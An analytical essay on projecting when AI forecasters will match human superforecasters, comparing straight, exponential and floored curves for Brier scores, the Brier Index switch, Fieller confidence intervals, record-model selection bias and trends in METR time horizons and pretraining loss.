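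Bastani and colleagues warned in their October 2025 post that the linear trend might not hold near the frontier and that "the last mile might prove hardest". The squared errors are one reason to take that warning seriously, though we can't tell from them alone where the slowdown begins.

### The dispute over how much room is left

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who regard AI as a "normal technology", think humans are already close to the floor. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Scott Alexander quoted this prediction in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). He wrote that he generally disagreed with them but had found no decisive refutation of it. He thought one or two more years of results would show whether AI levels off near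 the best humans or keeps improving.

Daniel Reeves replied the same month in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. Reeves expects AI to become vastly better than humans at most things, but only slightly better at forecasting, because most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. Reeves adds in a footnote that this prediction covers only the next couple of years and that a true superintelligence might do better.

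Reeves's evidence is a study that he helped to write. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared betting and prediction markets with very simple models. Their football model used only home advantage and each team's record over its last 16 games, and their baseball model worked the same way. Their film model used the number of screens and the number of web searches in the week before release. These were the root-mean-square errors:

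| Method | Football, chance of a home win | Baseball, chance of a home win | Films, log of opening revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for every event | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| Simple model | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Market | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

Squaring the figures for football and baseball gives Brier scores of about 0.21 for the football market and about 0.24 for the baseball market. Goel and colleagues also compared predictions of the points difference in football games, where the market's error was only 3% smaller than the simple model's. The film market's error was 6% smaller than its rival's.

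However, the gap between two methods can be small even when events are predictable. The film market removed 88% of the constant forecast's squared error, and the simple model removed 87%. For the points difference in football, the figures were 16% and 11%. The market's advantage was small in both cases, yet films were far more predictable than football games. Methods can also perform alike because they all lack the same information. Goel and colleagues checked the football market for obvious mistakes by adding the teams' identities to its predictions, which didn't improve them. That is good evidence that the market's predictions already reflected this information, but it doesn't rule out gains from information that nobody had collected.

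Alexander's second post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), argues that sport is a special case because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since fans would lose interest in predictable games. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They repeated the football comparison using only games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing record, which made up 37% of the total. The two markets' predictions of the points difference had errors of 13.0 and 13.2, compared with 13.5 for the simple model, so the markets' advantage stayed small. Alexander was not convinced, because forecasters do so much better on geopolitics than on football.

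He compares both with a forecaster who always says 50%. The football market beat that forecaster by 0.04 Brier points, and Metaculus's professional forecasters did so by 0.13, on mostly geopolitical questions. The professionals' score of about 0.12 shows that the floor for Metaculus's questions is well below the football market's 0.21. But the comparison is weak evidence about how much a forecaster could improve on the professionals, because always saying 50% is a very poor strategy when most answers are no. In the example with a yes rate of 8.9%, a forecaster could beat that strategy by 0.169 just by saying 8.9% every time.

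To estimate the remaining room, Alexander uses a scale on which always saying 50% scores −20, an average person scores 0, professional forecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. He puts Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, at 40 to 50. He then offers three anchors for the best possible AI, and estimates how confident each would be in an event that is going to happen when a prediction market says 50%:

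| The best AI's advance over the best humans is as large as… | Score | Average probability given to the event | Implied Brier gain over the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| the advance from simple models to markets in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% | 0.02 |
| Samotsvety's advance over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 0.03 |
| the advance of chess programs over human champions | 85 | 62% | 0.06 |

The last column, which is not Alexander's, uses the fact that a calibrated forecaster with a Brier score of B assigns an average probability of 1 − 2B to the actual outcome. The column applies only to questions on which the market is at 50%, where there is the most room for improvement. Even so, the smallest gain in the table is as large as GPT-4.5's deficit to the superforecasters in October 2025.

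Alexander calls some of these figures "napkin-math", and the second and third depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. The second anchor takes that score as 50, which is 15 points above the professionals, and adds another 15. One reviewer of the post thought 40 was more realistic under messy conditions, which would shrink the gap to 5 points and lower the second anchor from 65 to 45. The third anchor uses three times the same gap, so it would drop from 85 to around 55. The chess comparison has a deeper problem, because some of the distance between human and perfect forecasting scores comes from chance, whereas in chess, which has no dice or hidden pieces, all of it comes from human error. Alexander puts the odds at about 70–30 that AI will go far beyond top humans. The anchors make that outcome conceivable but provide little support for those odds.

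Evidence from other social data also points to diminishing returns. Goel and colleagues cite research in which corrected opinion polls predicted elections better than the Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running political prediction market. A model based on voters' views of a single issue also beat that market at picking winners, though not at predicting vote shares. In a series of forecasting contests on mostly economic and business data, simple methods such as weighted averages of past values did almost as well as the most sophisticated ones. These results make large gains from cleverer analysis of the same data less likely. But they compare only methods that existed at the time, so the floor could be lower than the best score in each contest.

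Disagreement between good forecasters gives a tighter limit on the floor. Two ideal forecasters with the same information would give the same forecast. If two real ones have equal Brier scores but typically differ by 20 percentage points, the average of their forecasts scores 0.01 better than either, so neither can be at the floor. If they typically differ by 10 points, the gain is 0.0025. Agreement is weaker evidence about the floor, because forecasters can make the same mistakes.

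The 2024 superforecaster median was probably not at the floor either, since a larger and better-organised panel could probably have beaten it. The Forecasting Research Institute also treats the median as a human reference point that AI systems may exceed, and wrote in July 2026 that likely parity did not mean its benchmark was saturated. There is therefore probably room to improve on the median, but the evidence from sports, films and analogies with chess is too indirect to show whether the possible improvement is closer to 0.01 or 0.05.

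## The same scores under straight, exponential and levelling-off curves

If the Brier score has to level off somewhere, perhaps a projection should use a curve that levels off too. To see how much that changes the parity date, we can compare curves using two models' scores from the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results. GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, scored 0.101. Each curve below passes exactly through both points, and its parity date is the day it reaches the superforecasters' score of 0.081.

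This calculation only illustrates how the choice of curve changes the projected date. It isn't a re-fit of the full data, and its dates aren't rival forecasts. The straight line through these two points reaches 0.081 in June 2026, while the line that Bastani and colleagues fitted to more models reaches that score in November 2026. The two-point line reaches it earlier because GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 both scored better than the fitted line.

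### Seven curves through two points

The two releases are 716 days apart, and the record score fell by 0.030 between them. On a straight line, the remaining 0.020 takes two thirds as long:

716 × 0.020 / 0.030 = 477 days

Counting from GPT-4.5's release, that is 19 June 2026.

The same method works on the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. GPT-4 scores 63.8% on it, GPT-4.5 scores 68.2% and the superforecasters score 71.5%. Before rounding, the models have gained 4.41 points and have 3.32 to go:

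716 × 3.32 / 4.41 = 539 days

Under exponential decay, the score falls by the same proportion each year instead of the same amount, so the calculation uses logarithms of ratios:

716 × ln(0.101/0.081) / ln(0.131/0.101) = 716 × 0.2207 / 0.2601 = 608 days

This curve levels off at zero, which is still too low. To make it level off at a floor, apply the decay to the distance above the floor. With a floor of 0.06, GPT-4 is 0.071 above it, GPT-4.5 is 0.041 above it and the superforecasters are 0.021 above it:

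716 × ln(0.041/0.021) / ln(0.071/0.041) = 716 × 0.6690 / 0.5491 = 872 days

A logistic curve is S-shaped, with a slow start, a steep middle and a slow end. Here it runs from 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, down to 0.06. If B is the Brier score, the quantity that rises steadily over time is ln[(0.25 − B)/(B − 0.06)]. It is 0.516 for GPT-4, 1.290 for GPT-4.5 and 2.085 for the superforecasters:

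716 × (2.085 − 1.290) / (1.290 − 0.516) = 735 days

In the table, t is the number of years since GPT-4's release.

| Curve | Brier score at time t | Days from GPT-4.5 to 0.081 | Parity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in Brier score | 0.131 − 0.0153t | 477 | June 2026 |
| Straight line in Brier Index | (0.3619 − 0.0225t)² | 539 | August 2026 |
| Exponential decay towards zero | 0.131 × e^(−0.133t) | 608 | October 2026 |
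| Logistic curve from 0.25 to a floor of 0.06 | 0.06 + 0.19 / (1 + e^(0.516 + 0.395t)) | 735 | March 2027 |
| Exponential decay to a floor of 0.06 | 0.06 + 0.071 × e^(−0.280t) | 872 | July 2027 |
| Exponential decay to a floor of 0.075 | 0.075 + 0.056 × e^(−0.391t) | 1,368 | November 2028 |
| Exponential decay to a floor of 0.081 or above | for 0.081: 0.081 + 0.050 × e^(−0.467t) | – | Never |

The last row covers any floor from 0.081 up to just under 0.101. Even if the events themselves were more predictable than that, a model's scores might level off that high because it couldn't read the news or because its developers ran out of ways to improve it.

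The logistic curve reaches the human score over four months before the exponential curve with the same floor. Its rate of decline depends on the score's distance from both the floor and 0.25. As the score falls, getting closer to the floor slows the decline, but getting further from 0.25 partly offsets this. The upper limit of 0.25 is a modelling choice, since a bad enough forecaster can score worse than that.

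### Where the floor starts to matter

The first three dates in the table fall within about four months of one another, although the curves behind them diverge widely later. The straight line in Brier score reaches a score of zero in October 2031, the straight line in Brier Index reaches it in April 2039, and the exponential curve never reaches it. The three curves give similar dates in 2026 because the target is close to the data. The models had already improved by 0.030 and had only 0.020 to go, which leaves the curves little room to diverge.

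The two curves' projected dates move further apart as the target gets further from GPT-4.5's score. The straight line reaches 0.091, halfway between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, in October 2025. The exponential curve with a floor of 0.075 reaches it seven months later, in May 2026. For the superforecasters' score of 0.081, the dates are 29 months apart, so doubling the distance from GPT-4.5's score roughly quadruples the disagreement.

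The distance between the target and the floor matters even more. The next table uses exponential decay and changes only the floor. The top row is a straight line, because exponential decay approaches a straight line as the floor drops toward minus infinity.

| Floor | Share of GPT-4.5's error above the floor that a model must remove | Improvement per year on reaching 0.081 | Parity date |
|---|---|---|---|
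| None (straight line) | – | 0.0153 | June 2026 |
| 0 | 20% | 0.0107 | October 2026 |
| 0.03 | 28% | 0.0092 | December 2026 |
| 0.06 | 49% | 0.0059 | July 2027 |
| 0.07 | 65% | 0.0038 | February 2028 |
| 0.075 | 77% | 0.0023 | November 2028 |
| 0.08 | 95% | 0.0005 | November 2031 |

Raising the floor from 0 to 0.03 delays parity by two months. Raising it from 0.075 to 0.08, a change one sixth as large, delays parity by three years. The curve is still falling quickly when it crosses the human score if the floor is far below that score, but if the floor is just below it, the curve is nearly flat by then and takes a long time to fall the last few thousandths.

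An error in the human score also shifts the projected date more when the curve is flatter. If the superforecasters' true score is 0.080 or 0.082 rather than 0.081, the straight-line date moves by 24 days, while the date from a levelling-off curve with a floor of 0.075 moves by about five months.

Once a curve has a floor, its shape affects the projected date less than the height of the floor does. A logistic curve with a floor of 0.075 reaches 0.081 in April 2028. Raising the floor from 0.06 to 0.075 delays the logistic date by 13 months and the exponential date by 16. Switching from the exponential to the logistic curve brings the date forward by only about four and a half months at the lower floor and seven at the higher one. An analyst who switches to a more realistic curve therefore has to assume a value for the floor, which nobody has measured, and the projected date depends mostly on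 that value.

Using a straight line avoids that problem only by assuming the floor is too far away to matter. That may be a reasonable approximation for a short extrapolation, but it puts the date at the early end of the range, since every levelling-off curve through the same two points gives a later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement of likely parity doesn't show which curve was right, because the systems involved used scaffolds, unlike GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

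### Two meanings of "exponential"

When an error decays exponentially, each year's improvement is smaller than the last, whereas people who say AI is improving exponentially usually mean that progress is getting faster. On the curve that decays towards zero, the score falls by 0.016 in the first year after GPT-4's release, 0.014 in the second and 0.013 in the third.

Accelerating improvement needs a different formula. Suppose that the yearly improvement doubles every year. The curve through GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 is then

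Brier score = 0.131 − 0.0104 × (2^t − 1)

The exponential curve reaches the superforecasters' 0.081 in September 2025, nine months before the straight line. It falls below 0.06 about five months later and reaches zero in December 2026, after which it predicts negative scores, which are impossible. If the yearly improvement instead grows by a gentler 20% a year, the curve matches the superforecasters in February 2026 and reaches zero at the end of 2028. Both dates for matching the superforecasters were too early, since the best ForecastBench entries still trailed them by 0.017 in March 2026, even with scaffolds.

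Acceleration is a more natural assumption for measures of ability that have no upper limit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. This "time horizon" can grow indefinitely, and METR found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR chose such a measure partly because a bounded score such as percentage accuracy can't show exponential growth.

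Even for METR's time horizons, people disagree about the shape of the curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so growth in the time horizon should already have started to slow. Its squared error was much smaller than that of METR's exponential fitted to the same models (27 against 340), but this is weak evidence. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise that error, whereas METR fitted a line to the logarithms of the time horizons, which gives the largest values much less weight. Ge and colleagues also describe continued exponential growth as plausible, and argue that data alone can't rule out either future.

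Later evidence points towards acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of AI ability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to earlier models and tested how well it predicted later ones. On three of the four measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, progress had sped up since 2023. A pair of straight lines described this best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. All three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Forecasts take longer to check because the outcome has to be known first.

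Language models' abilities can grow rapidly while their Brier scores fall more and more slowly. On the curve with a floor of 0.06, the error above the floor halves about every two and a half years. If the time horizon doubles every seven months over the same period, that error falls by 15% with each doubling. These cuts come at a steady pace, but each lowers the score by less than the one before because it applies to a smaller remaining error. This is only a way to reconcile the two trends, since nobody has shown that forecasting error depends on the time horizon in this way.

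### The switch to the Brier Index

The Forecasting Research Institute faced the problem of choosing a curve in March 2026, when it made the Brier Index its main measure. Kučinskas and colleagues wanted a score that decision-makers could understand. A Brier score is in squared units of probability, so it is hard to tell whether 0.086 is good or a gap of 0.017 is large. Taking the square root converts the score to units of probability, and subtracting the result from 1 makes higher scores better.

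On the new scale, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50%, and one with perfect foresight scores 100%. The superforecasters' 70.6% is the score someone would get by giving a 70.6% chance to every event that happens and a 29.4% chance to every event that doesn't. It doesn't mean that they were right 70.6% of the time. A forecaster who gave a 51% chance to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would always lean the right way but score only 51%.

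The switch left the order of the leaderboard unchanged, because a lower Brier score always gives a higher index. But it moved the projected parity date from March to May 2027, although the forecasts and outcomes were the same. Kučinskas and colleagues call the difference a "modeling artifact", and it comes from the square root. Cutting a Brier score by 0.01 adds 1.0 point to the index if the score starts at 0.25, 1.6 points if it starts at 0.10 and 2.4 points if it starts at 0.05. The index is a convex function of the Brier score, so it curves upwards when the Brier score falls in a straight line.

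The index gives a later date because the institute fits a straight line to it as well. Steady progress looks like acceleration on the index, so beyond the last data point the curve bends up and away from the line, and the line takes longer to reach the human score.

In the two-model illustration, the straight line in Brier score reaches 0.081, or 71.5% on the index, on 19 June 2026. The straight line in the index is at 71.2% on that date. It rises by 2.25 points a year, so it takes another two months to reach 71.5%.

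Converted back to Brier scores, the index line's yearly improvement slows from 0.0163 at GPT-4's score to 0.0143 at GPT-4.5's and 0.0128 at the superforecasters'. This slowdown is milder than under exponential decay towards zero. The index line also does not account for the floor. If the lowest achievable Brier score is 0.06, the highest achievable index is 75.5%, and the line passes that in May 2028.

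Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that they "don't have strong evidence" that progress is closer to linear on either scale. They adopted the index because it is easier to read, and the later parity date was a side effect. The argument about floors slightly favours the index, because it builds in some slowing. But the two-month difference between the parity dates is small next to their 95% intervals, which are about two years wide. Each interval also assumes that progress is linear on its own scale.

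The choice of models can affect the projected date more than the choice of scale. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and the preview of Grok 4.20 in October 2025, the best index rose by 2.4 points, leaving a gap of 2.7. At that pace the gap would close in about thirteen and a half months, around the end of November 2026. The line through the longer series of record models gives May 2027, nearly six months later.

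The scale also affects how large a gap appears. In the April 2026 index, superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI entrant scored 75.8. Good Judgment converted these back to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, and concluded that the AI's error rate was about 50% larger. Because Brier scores use squared errors, taking their square roots gives typical errors of 19.7 percentage points for the superforecasters and 24.2 for the AI, so it is also correct to say that the AI's error was 23% larger.

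### Side effects of the new scale

Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, meaning that honest forecasts earn the best expected score. A reader pointed out that for a single forecast the index equals 100 × (1 − |f − o|), which depends on the absolute error and so rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction.

The flaw has little effect on the leaderboard. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores over hundreds of questions before taking the square root, and the average of many scores varies little by chance. Even with ten independent questions that each have a 70% chance of resolving yes, the forecast that maximises the expected index is very close to 70%. If the institute instead computed an index for each question and averaged those, it would be ranking forecasters by absolute error, and the rankings would change.

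The square root also makes the gaps between forecasters shrink on the index when the benchmark's questions get harder. The average difficulty of market questions rose by 37% in four months of 2026, which raised every forecaster's Brier score on them by the same amount and left the gaps between those scores unchanged. Dominus compared the superforecasters with a hypothetical forecaster who submits the market price on the day forecasts are due. The superforecasters' lead on market questions fell from 3.99 index points in April to 3.34 in August, although their forecasts and their adjusted score had not changed.

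An analyst who saw only the index might conclude that the market had caught up a little. The effect on a parity date is much smaller, because the models' past gains shrink along with the remaining gap. Adding 0.02 to all three Brier scores in the two-model example moves the index date only ten days earlier. The leaderboard file is a bigger problem because it switched from Brier scores to index values on 4 March 2026 without renaming its columns. Anyone fitting a trend across that date first has to convert the values on one side of it.

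Metaculus bases its projection on a different scale, its peer score. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a straight line through the scores of leading models reaches Metaculus's professional forecasters around June 2027. The best model trailed them by about 16 points, and leading models were gaining about 0.9 points a month. That date is close to ForecastBench's May 2027, but the agreement is little evidence about the choice of scale, because the questions, humans and bots were all different. Metaculus's line covers simple bots that receive current news and average five forecasts. The five best bots with more elaborate scaffolds beat their simple counterparts by 5 to 11 points, which at 0.9 points a month equals six months to a year of progress in the underlying models.

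## How uncertain a projected crossing date is

The two-model example treated every score as exact. Real scores are estimates from a few hundred questions, and small errors in them can move the projected parity date by years, even if progress is perfectly linear.

### A gap divided by a slope

If the trend is linear, the wait until parity is the remaining gap divided by the yearly improvement. With a gap of 0.020 and an improvement of 0.016 a year, the wait is 15 months. It is 5 months shorter if the true improvement is 0.024 a year, and 15 months longer if it is 0.008. As the improvement approaches zero, the wait grows without limit.

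If a fitted trend line is y = α + βx, it reaches y₀ at x = (y₀ − α)/β. Franz (2007) gives this calculation as an example in *Ratios*, a guide for researchers who divide one noisy measurement by another. The usual interval of two standard errors either side can fail badly here, because the divisor, the slope β, is uncertain and may be close to zero.

The statistician Edgar Fieller found a sound way to calculate an interval for the parity date. The interval includes every date on which the human score is within the fitted line's margin of error. Any error in the slope grows as the line extends further from the data, so the margin widens and late dates are included more easily than early ones.

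To put this in symbols, count time t in years from the average release date of the models. Let G be the line's distance above the human score at that point and e its 95% margin of error. Let b be the yearly improvement and m its margin. A date stays in the interval if

(G − bt)² ≤ e² + m²t²

Suppose G is 0.032, e is 0.006 and b is 0.016, so the projected parity date is two years after the average release. The interval then depends on how precisely we know the slope:

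| Margin of error on the improvement of 0.016 a year | Earliest date, relative to the projection | Latest date, relative to the projection |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.004 | 6 months before | 10 months after |
| ±0.008 | 9 months before | 25 months after |
| ±0.012 | 11 months before | 6 years after |
| ±0.015 | 12 months before | 30 years after |
| ±0.016 | 12 months before | No limit |

The data in the last row are consistent with the models not improving at all, and so with them never reaching parity. As Franz explains, the interval has two ends only if the slope differs significantly from zero.

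An unlimited interval can be valid, even though it looks like a malfunction. Any method that always gives an earliest and a latest date can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. One such method is the ordinary bootstrap, which recalculates the ratio from many random resamples of the data. An analyst who publishes a parity date only when Fieller's interval is finite has the same problem.

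### Published intervals

The next table shows how far published 95% intervals extend on each side of the projected date. The last row comes from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which projected when AI agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks.

| Projection | Date | Months before | Months after |
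|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions, October 2025 | March 2026 | 12 | 33 |
| ForecastBench dataset questions, October 2025 | June 2026 | 7 | 10 |
| ForecastBench overall, October 2025 | November 2026 | 11 | 14 |
| ForecastBench overall, January 2026 | November 2026 | 10 | 12 |
| ForecastBench Brier score, March 2026 | March 2027 | 13 | 10 |
| ForecastBench Brier Index, March 2026 | May 2027 | 13 | 12 |
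| RE-Bench, February 2025 | December 2026 | 16 | 77 |

The interval for market questions runs from March 2025 to December 2028 and extends nearly three times as far after the projected date as before it. It resembles the ±0.008 row of the worked example, in which the slope is uncertain by half its value. When Bastani and colleagues published the interval, its early end was already seven months in the past, and superforecasters still led on market questions. The interval covers the dates when the fitted line might cross the human score, and doesn't take into account whether any model had reached that score.

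The two intervals from March 2026 extend further before the projected date than after it. Fieller's method can't produce such an interval when the projected date is later than the models' average release date, so the Forecasting Research Institute presumably used another method.

The choice of method matters most for Karger and colleagues' 2024 projection from training computation. They gave an upper limit for the threshold, but the slope was only just significant, so their case is close to the last row of the worked example. On the plot's logarithmic scale, the midpoint of Fieller's interval would be more than twenty times as far from the average model as the threshold is. Reaching that midpoint would take far more computation than anyone could perform, so the data give no useful upper limit.

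Data from newer models can't narrow this interval much, because companies have stopped disclosing how much computation they use for training. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public data on 62 AI systems and found no estimate of training computation for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026.

### Errors outside the fitted line

Kučinskas and colleagues state that their intervals cover uncertainty in the linear fit but not uncertainty about whether progress will stay linear. They also note that they had only a few record-setting models, spread over roughly two years.

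The intervals also appear to leave out uncertainty in the human score. The 2024 interval for the superforecaster median was 0.076 to 0.116, or about ±0.020. If model scores improve by 0.016 a year, an error that large moves the parity date by 15 months in either direction. If we assume this error is independent of the error in the October 2025 projection, combining the two widens that projection's interval from 25 months to about 39.

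That is probably too pessimistic. Much of the ±0.020 comes from luck in which questions the superforecasters faced, and this luck partly cancels out when the models and the superforecasters answer the same questions or when a common benchmark measures the questions' difficulty. For market questions, that benchmark is the market price. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173 on their 57 resolved questions, with an interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Market questions make up half of the overall score, so this margin of about ±0.017 becomes ±0.0085 overall, which moves the date by about six months. Dataset questions add some error, and so does the choice of these 39 superforecasters, which resampling the questions doesn't capture. Costa warns against treating one historical human score as "a fixed species-level constant".

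Changes to a benchmark can also alter a slope. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has had two versions. Across the seven models measured with both, Costa found that each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A doubling time of seven months on the old version would become less than six months on the new one, with no change in the models. ForecastBench's revisions to old scores are a smaller example, and they are the most likely reason its projected date slipped by four months in early 2026.

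The standard formulas also assume that the models' errors are independent. When models answer the same questions, surprising outcomes affect all their scores, so scores from ten models tested on one batch of questions provide less information than scores from ten tested on separate batches. Costa makes a similar point about AI measurements in general. Of the 71 measurements in the audit, 52 came from a single METR programme, and their errors may be correlated because they share tasks and procedures.

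### Why record models are a poor sample

Fitting only the record models is reasonable if the question is when the best AI will match the best humans. But it leaves so few points that the fit has to be extremely close before Fieller's interval has a latest date:

| Record models | Share of variation the line must explain for a finite 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99.4% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 6 | 66% |
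| 8 | 50% |
| 10 | 40% |

The mid-2025 projections of December 2028 and May 2034 each came from a line fitted to three record-setting models. Their author gave no intervals for the lines, and Fieller's method would have given no latest date for the crossing unless the three scores lay almost exactly on a straight line.

Even this is too generous, because a series of records can only improve. Suppose twenty equally skilled models come out over two years, and luck gives their measured scores a standard deviation of 0.005. On average, three or four of them will set a record (counting the first), and the final record will be about 0.009 better than the first model's score. An analyst would mistake this for steady progress. Real models differ in skill, so luck explains less of their trend, but it still tends to make the slope too steep and the latest record too good. Both errors make the projected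 parity date too early.

The problem gets worse as more systems enter. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 entries on enough market questions for Dominus to compare them with the market price. Two beat it by a margin that would count as significant in a single test: a system from Cassi AI and the superforecaster median. None did so after a correction for the number of tests. For 90 of the entries, a true difference of zero was plausible, and luck alone would be expected to push about two of those past the threshold. (Other people had already singled out both of the leading entries, which makes luck a less convincing explanation for them.)

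A lucky record also hides later progress. If luck makes a model's score 0.005 too good, later models have to improve on its true skill by more than 0.005 to set a record. The Forecasting Research Institute reduces the effect of luck by waiting 50 days before it ranks a model. Even then, according to Dominus, the institute's stability analysis found that only about 70% of models in the top quarter for market questions stayed there.

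The choice of record models can strongly affect a projected crossing date. In the October 2025 projections, the overall date was later than the dates for both question types, most likely because different models held the records on each. The overall date was also later than both in the January 2026 update by Bastani and colleagues.

We can estimate the size of this effect from the October slopes. The average of the dataset and market lines reaches the human score around the end of April 2026, more than six months before the overall line does. By November 2026 that average would be 0.009 better than the superforecasters' score. Some of this advantage is real, since a team could use a different model for each type of question, but some is luck, because we pick the best model separately on each half and each pick can favor a model that scored well by chance.

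Epoch AI checked whether its analysis of AI progress depended on the choice of models by repeating it with four data sets: record models, the main numbered releases from three large companies, the best score available on each day, and a daily series that rises smoothly from one record to the next. The smooth series prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. Epoch AI's main conclusions held for all four. Nobody seems to have published the same check for ForecastBench.

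### Can early data reveal a bend?

The straight line and the curve with a floor of 0.075 both pass through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, but they reach the superforecasters' score 29 months apart. Halfway between the two releases, the line is at 0.116 and the curve at 0.113. An analyst would need scores accurate to about 0.001 to tell them apart, but the 95% interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in 2024 was 0.047 wide. A year after GPT-4.5, the line and the curve differ by 0.007, which is still hard to detect with a handful of models.

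The same difficulty affects measures that are still rising quickly. An S-shaped logistic curve starts out almost identical to an exponential one. It is 5% below the exponential when it reaches 5% of its ceiling, and 20% below when it reaches 20%. Early data therefore contain very little information about where the ceiling is.

METR's time horizons have become the main test case. In its original study, METR found that an exponential curve explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. It also fitted an S-shaped curve, which put the point where growth would begin to slow far in the future. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to newer data, and it put that point eight months earlier.

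They also proposed a second model, in which a system's ability is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the ability to reason step by step. The first curve was steepest in November 2024, and the second would be steepest in June 2026. The product of several such curves can look exponential as long as new ones keep arriving, so on this view further growth depends on another breakthrough as large as reasoning. This model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so even perfect data up to then could hardly have distinguished the two.

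The simpler curve failed sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that growth continued with the next model released, where the curve had begun to flatten. One model can't establish that growth will stay exponential, but it casts serious doubt on a slowdown date estimated from 15 models. Epoch AI's finding in April that progress on the same measure had sped up adds to that doubt.

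The post also cites older cases in which the United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power, but both trends continued. These failures show that a forecaster can be right that a trend must eventually level off and still be wrong by decades about when. The failures are hand-picked, however, and the post includes one trend that did flatten, the airspeed record.

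Astral Codex Ten recommends applying Lindy's law to trends that nobody understands. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest version, a trend that has lasted A months has a probability of A/(A + B) of lasting another B months. In October 2025 the Brier-score trend was 31 months old, counting from GPT-4, and had to continue for 13 more months to reach parity on schedule. Under this rule, the probability of that was 31/44, or about 70%.

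So the slope would have a 30% chance of changing before the projected date, which the published interval doesn't account for. This figure is crude, and the change could go in either direction. Lindy's law also doesn't account for the floor on Brier scores, which makes a slowdown more likely as models approach it.

### A slope that changed in 2026

A recent example of a broken trend comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text after the first and largest stage of its training. Loss is also a forecasting score, based on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each next piece of text. Like the Brier score, it has a floor, because text is never fully predictable.

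*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to those measurements. In that fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

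At the end of 2025, an analyst with these data would have expected a further fall of 0.05 to take more than two years. At the new rate it takes about four months. The earlier points showed no sign of this acceleration, and an interval based on their scatter around the line would have been much too narrow. Knowing that the score has a floor wouldn't have helped, because the decline must slow eventually but can speed up first.

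The new slope may not last. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch is partly a one-off catch-up, and extending it would overestimate future progress. The two-line fit has only a few months of data after the break, which is too little to distinguish a catch-up from a lasting change.

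A break in one measure also doesn't imply a break in others. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad indices of AI capability show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Forecasting accuracy depends on both training stages and on scaffolds, so the loss data are weak evidence about the slope of Brier scores, though better evidence that slopes can change abruptly.

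### What backtests have found

A backtest fits a curve to old data and checks its predictions against newer data. Pimpale and colleagues did this for 38 language models and six benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, science and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. These were the typical errors for record models, in percentage points of benchmark score:

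| Intermediate step | Starting from release date | Starting from training computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| General ability, estimated from many benchmarks | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The best method first predicted a model's general ability from its release date and then converted that into a benchmark score. The conversion step could use every model, not just the record-setting ones, which eases the shortage of data. On a benchmark where scores rise 20 points a year, an error of 8.2 points moves a crossing date by about five months. The errors of the best and worst methods differ by more than a factor of two, but each test had so few record-setting models that the ranking could easily change with another data set.

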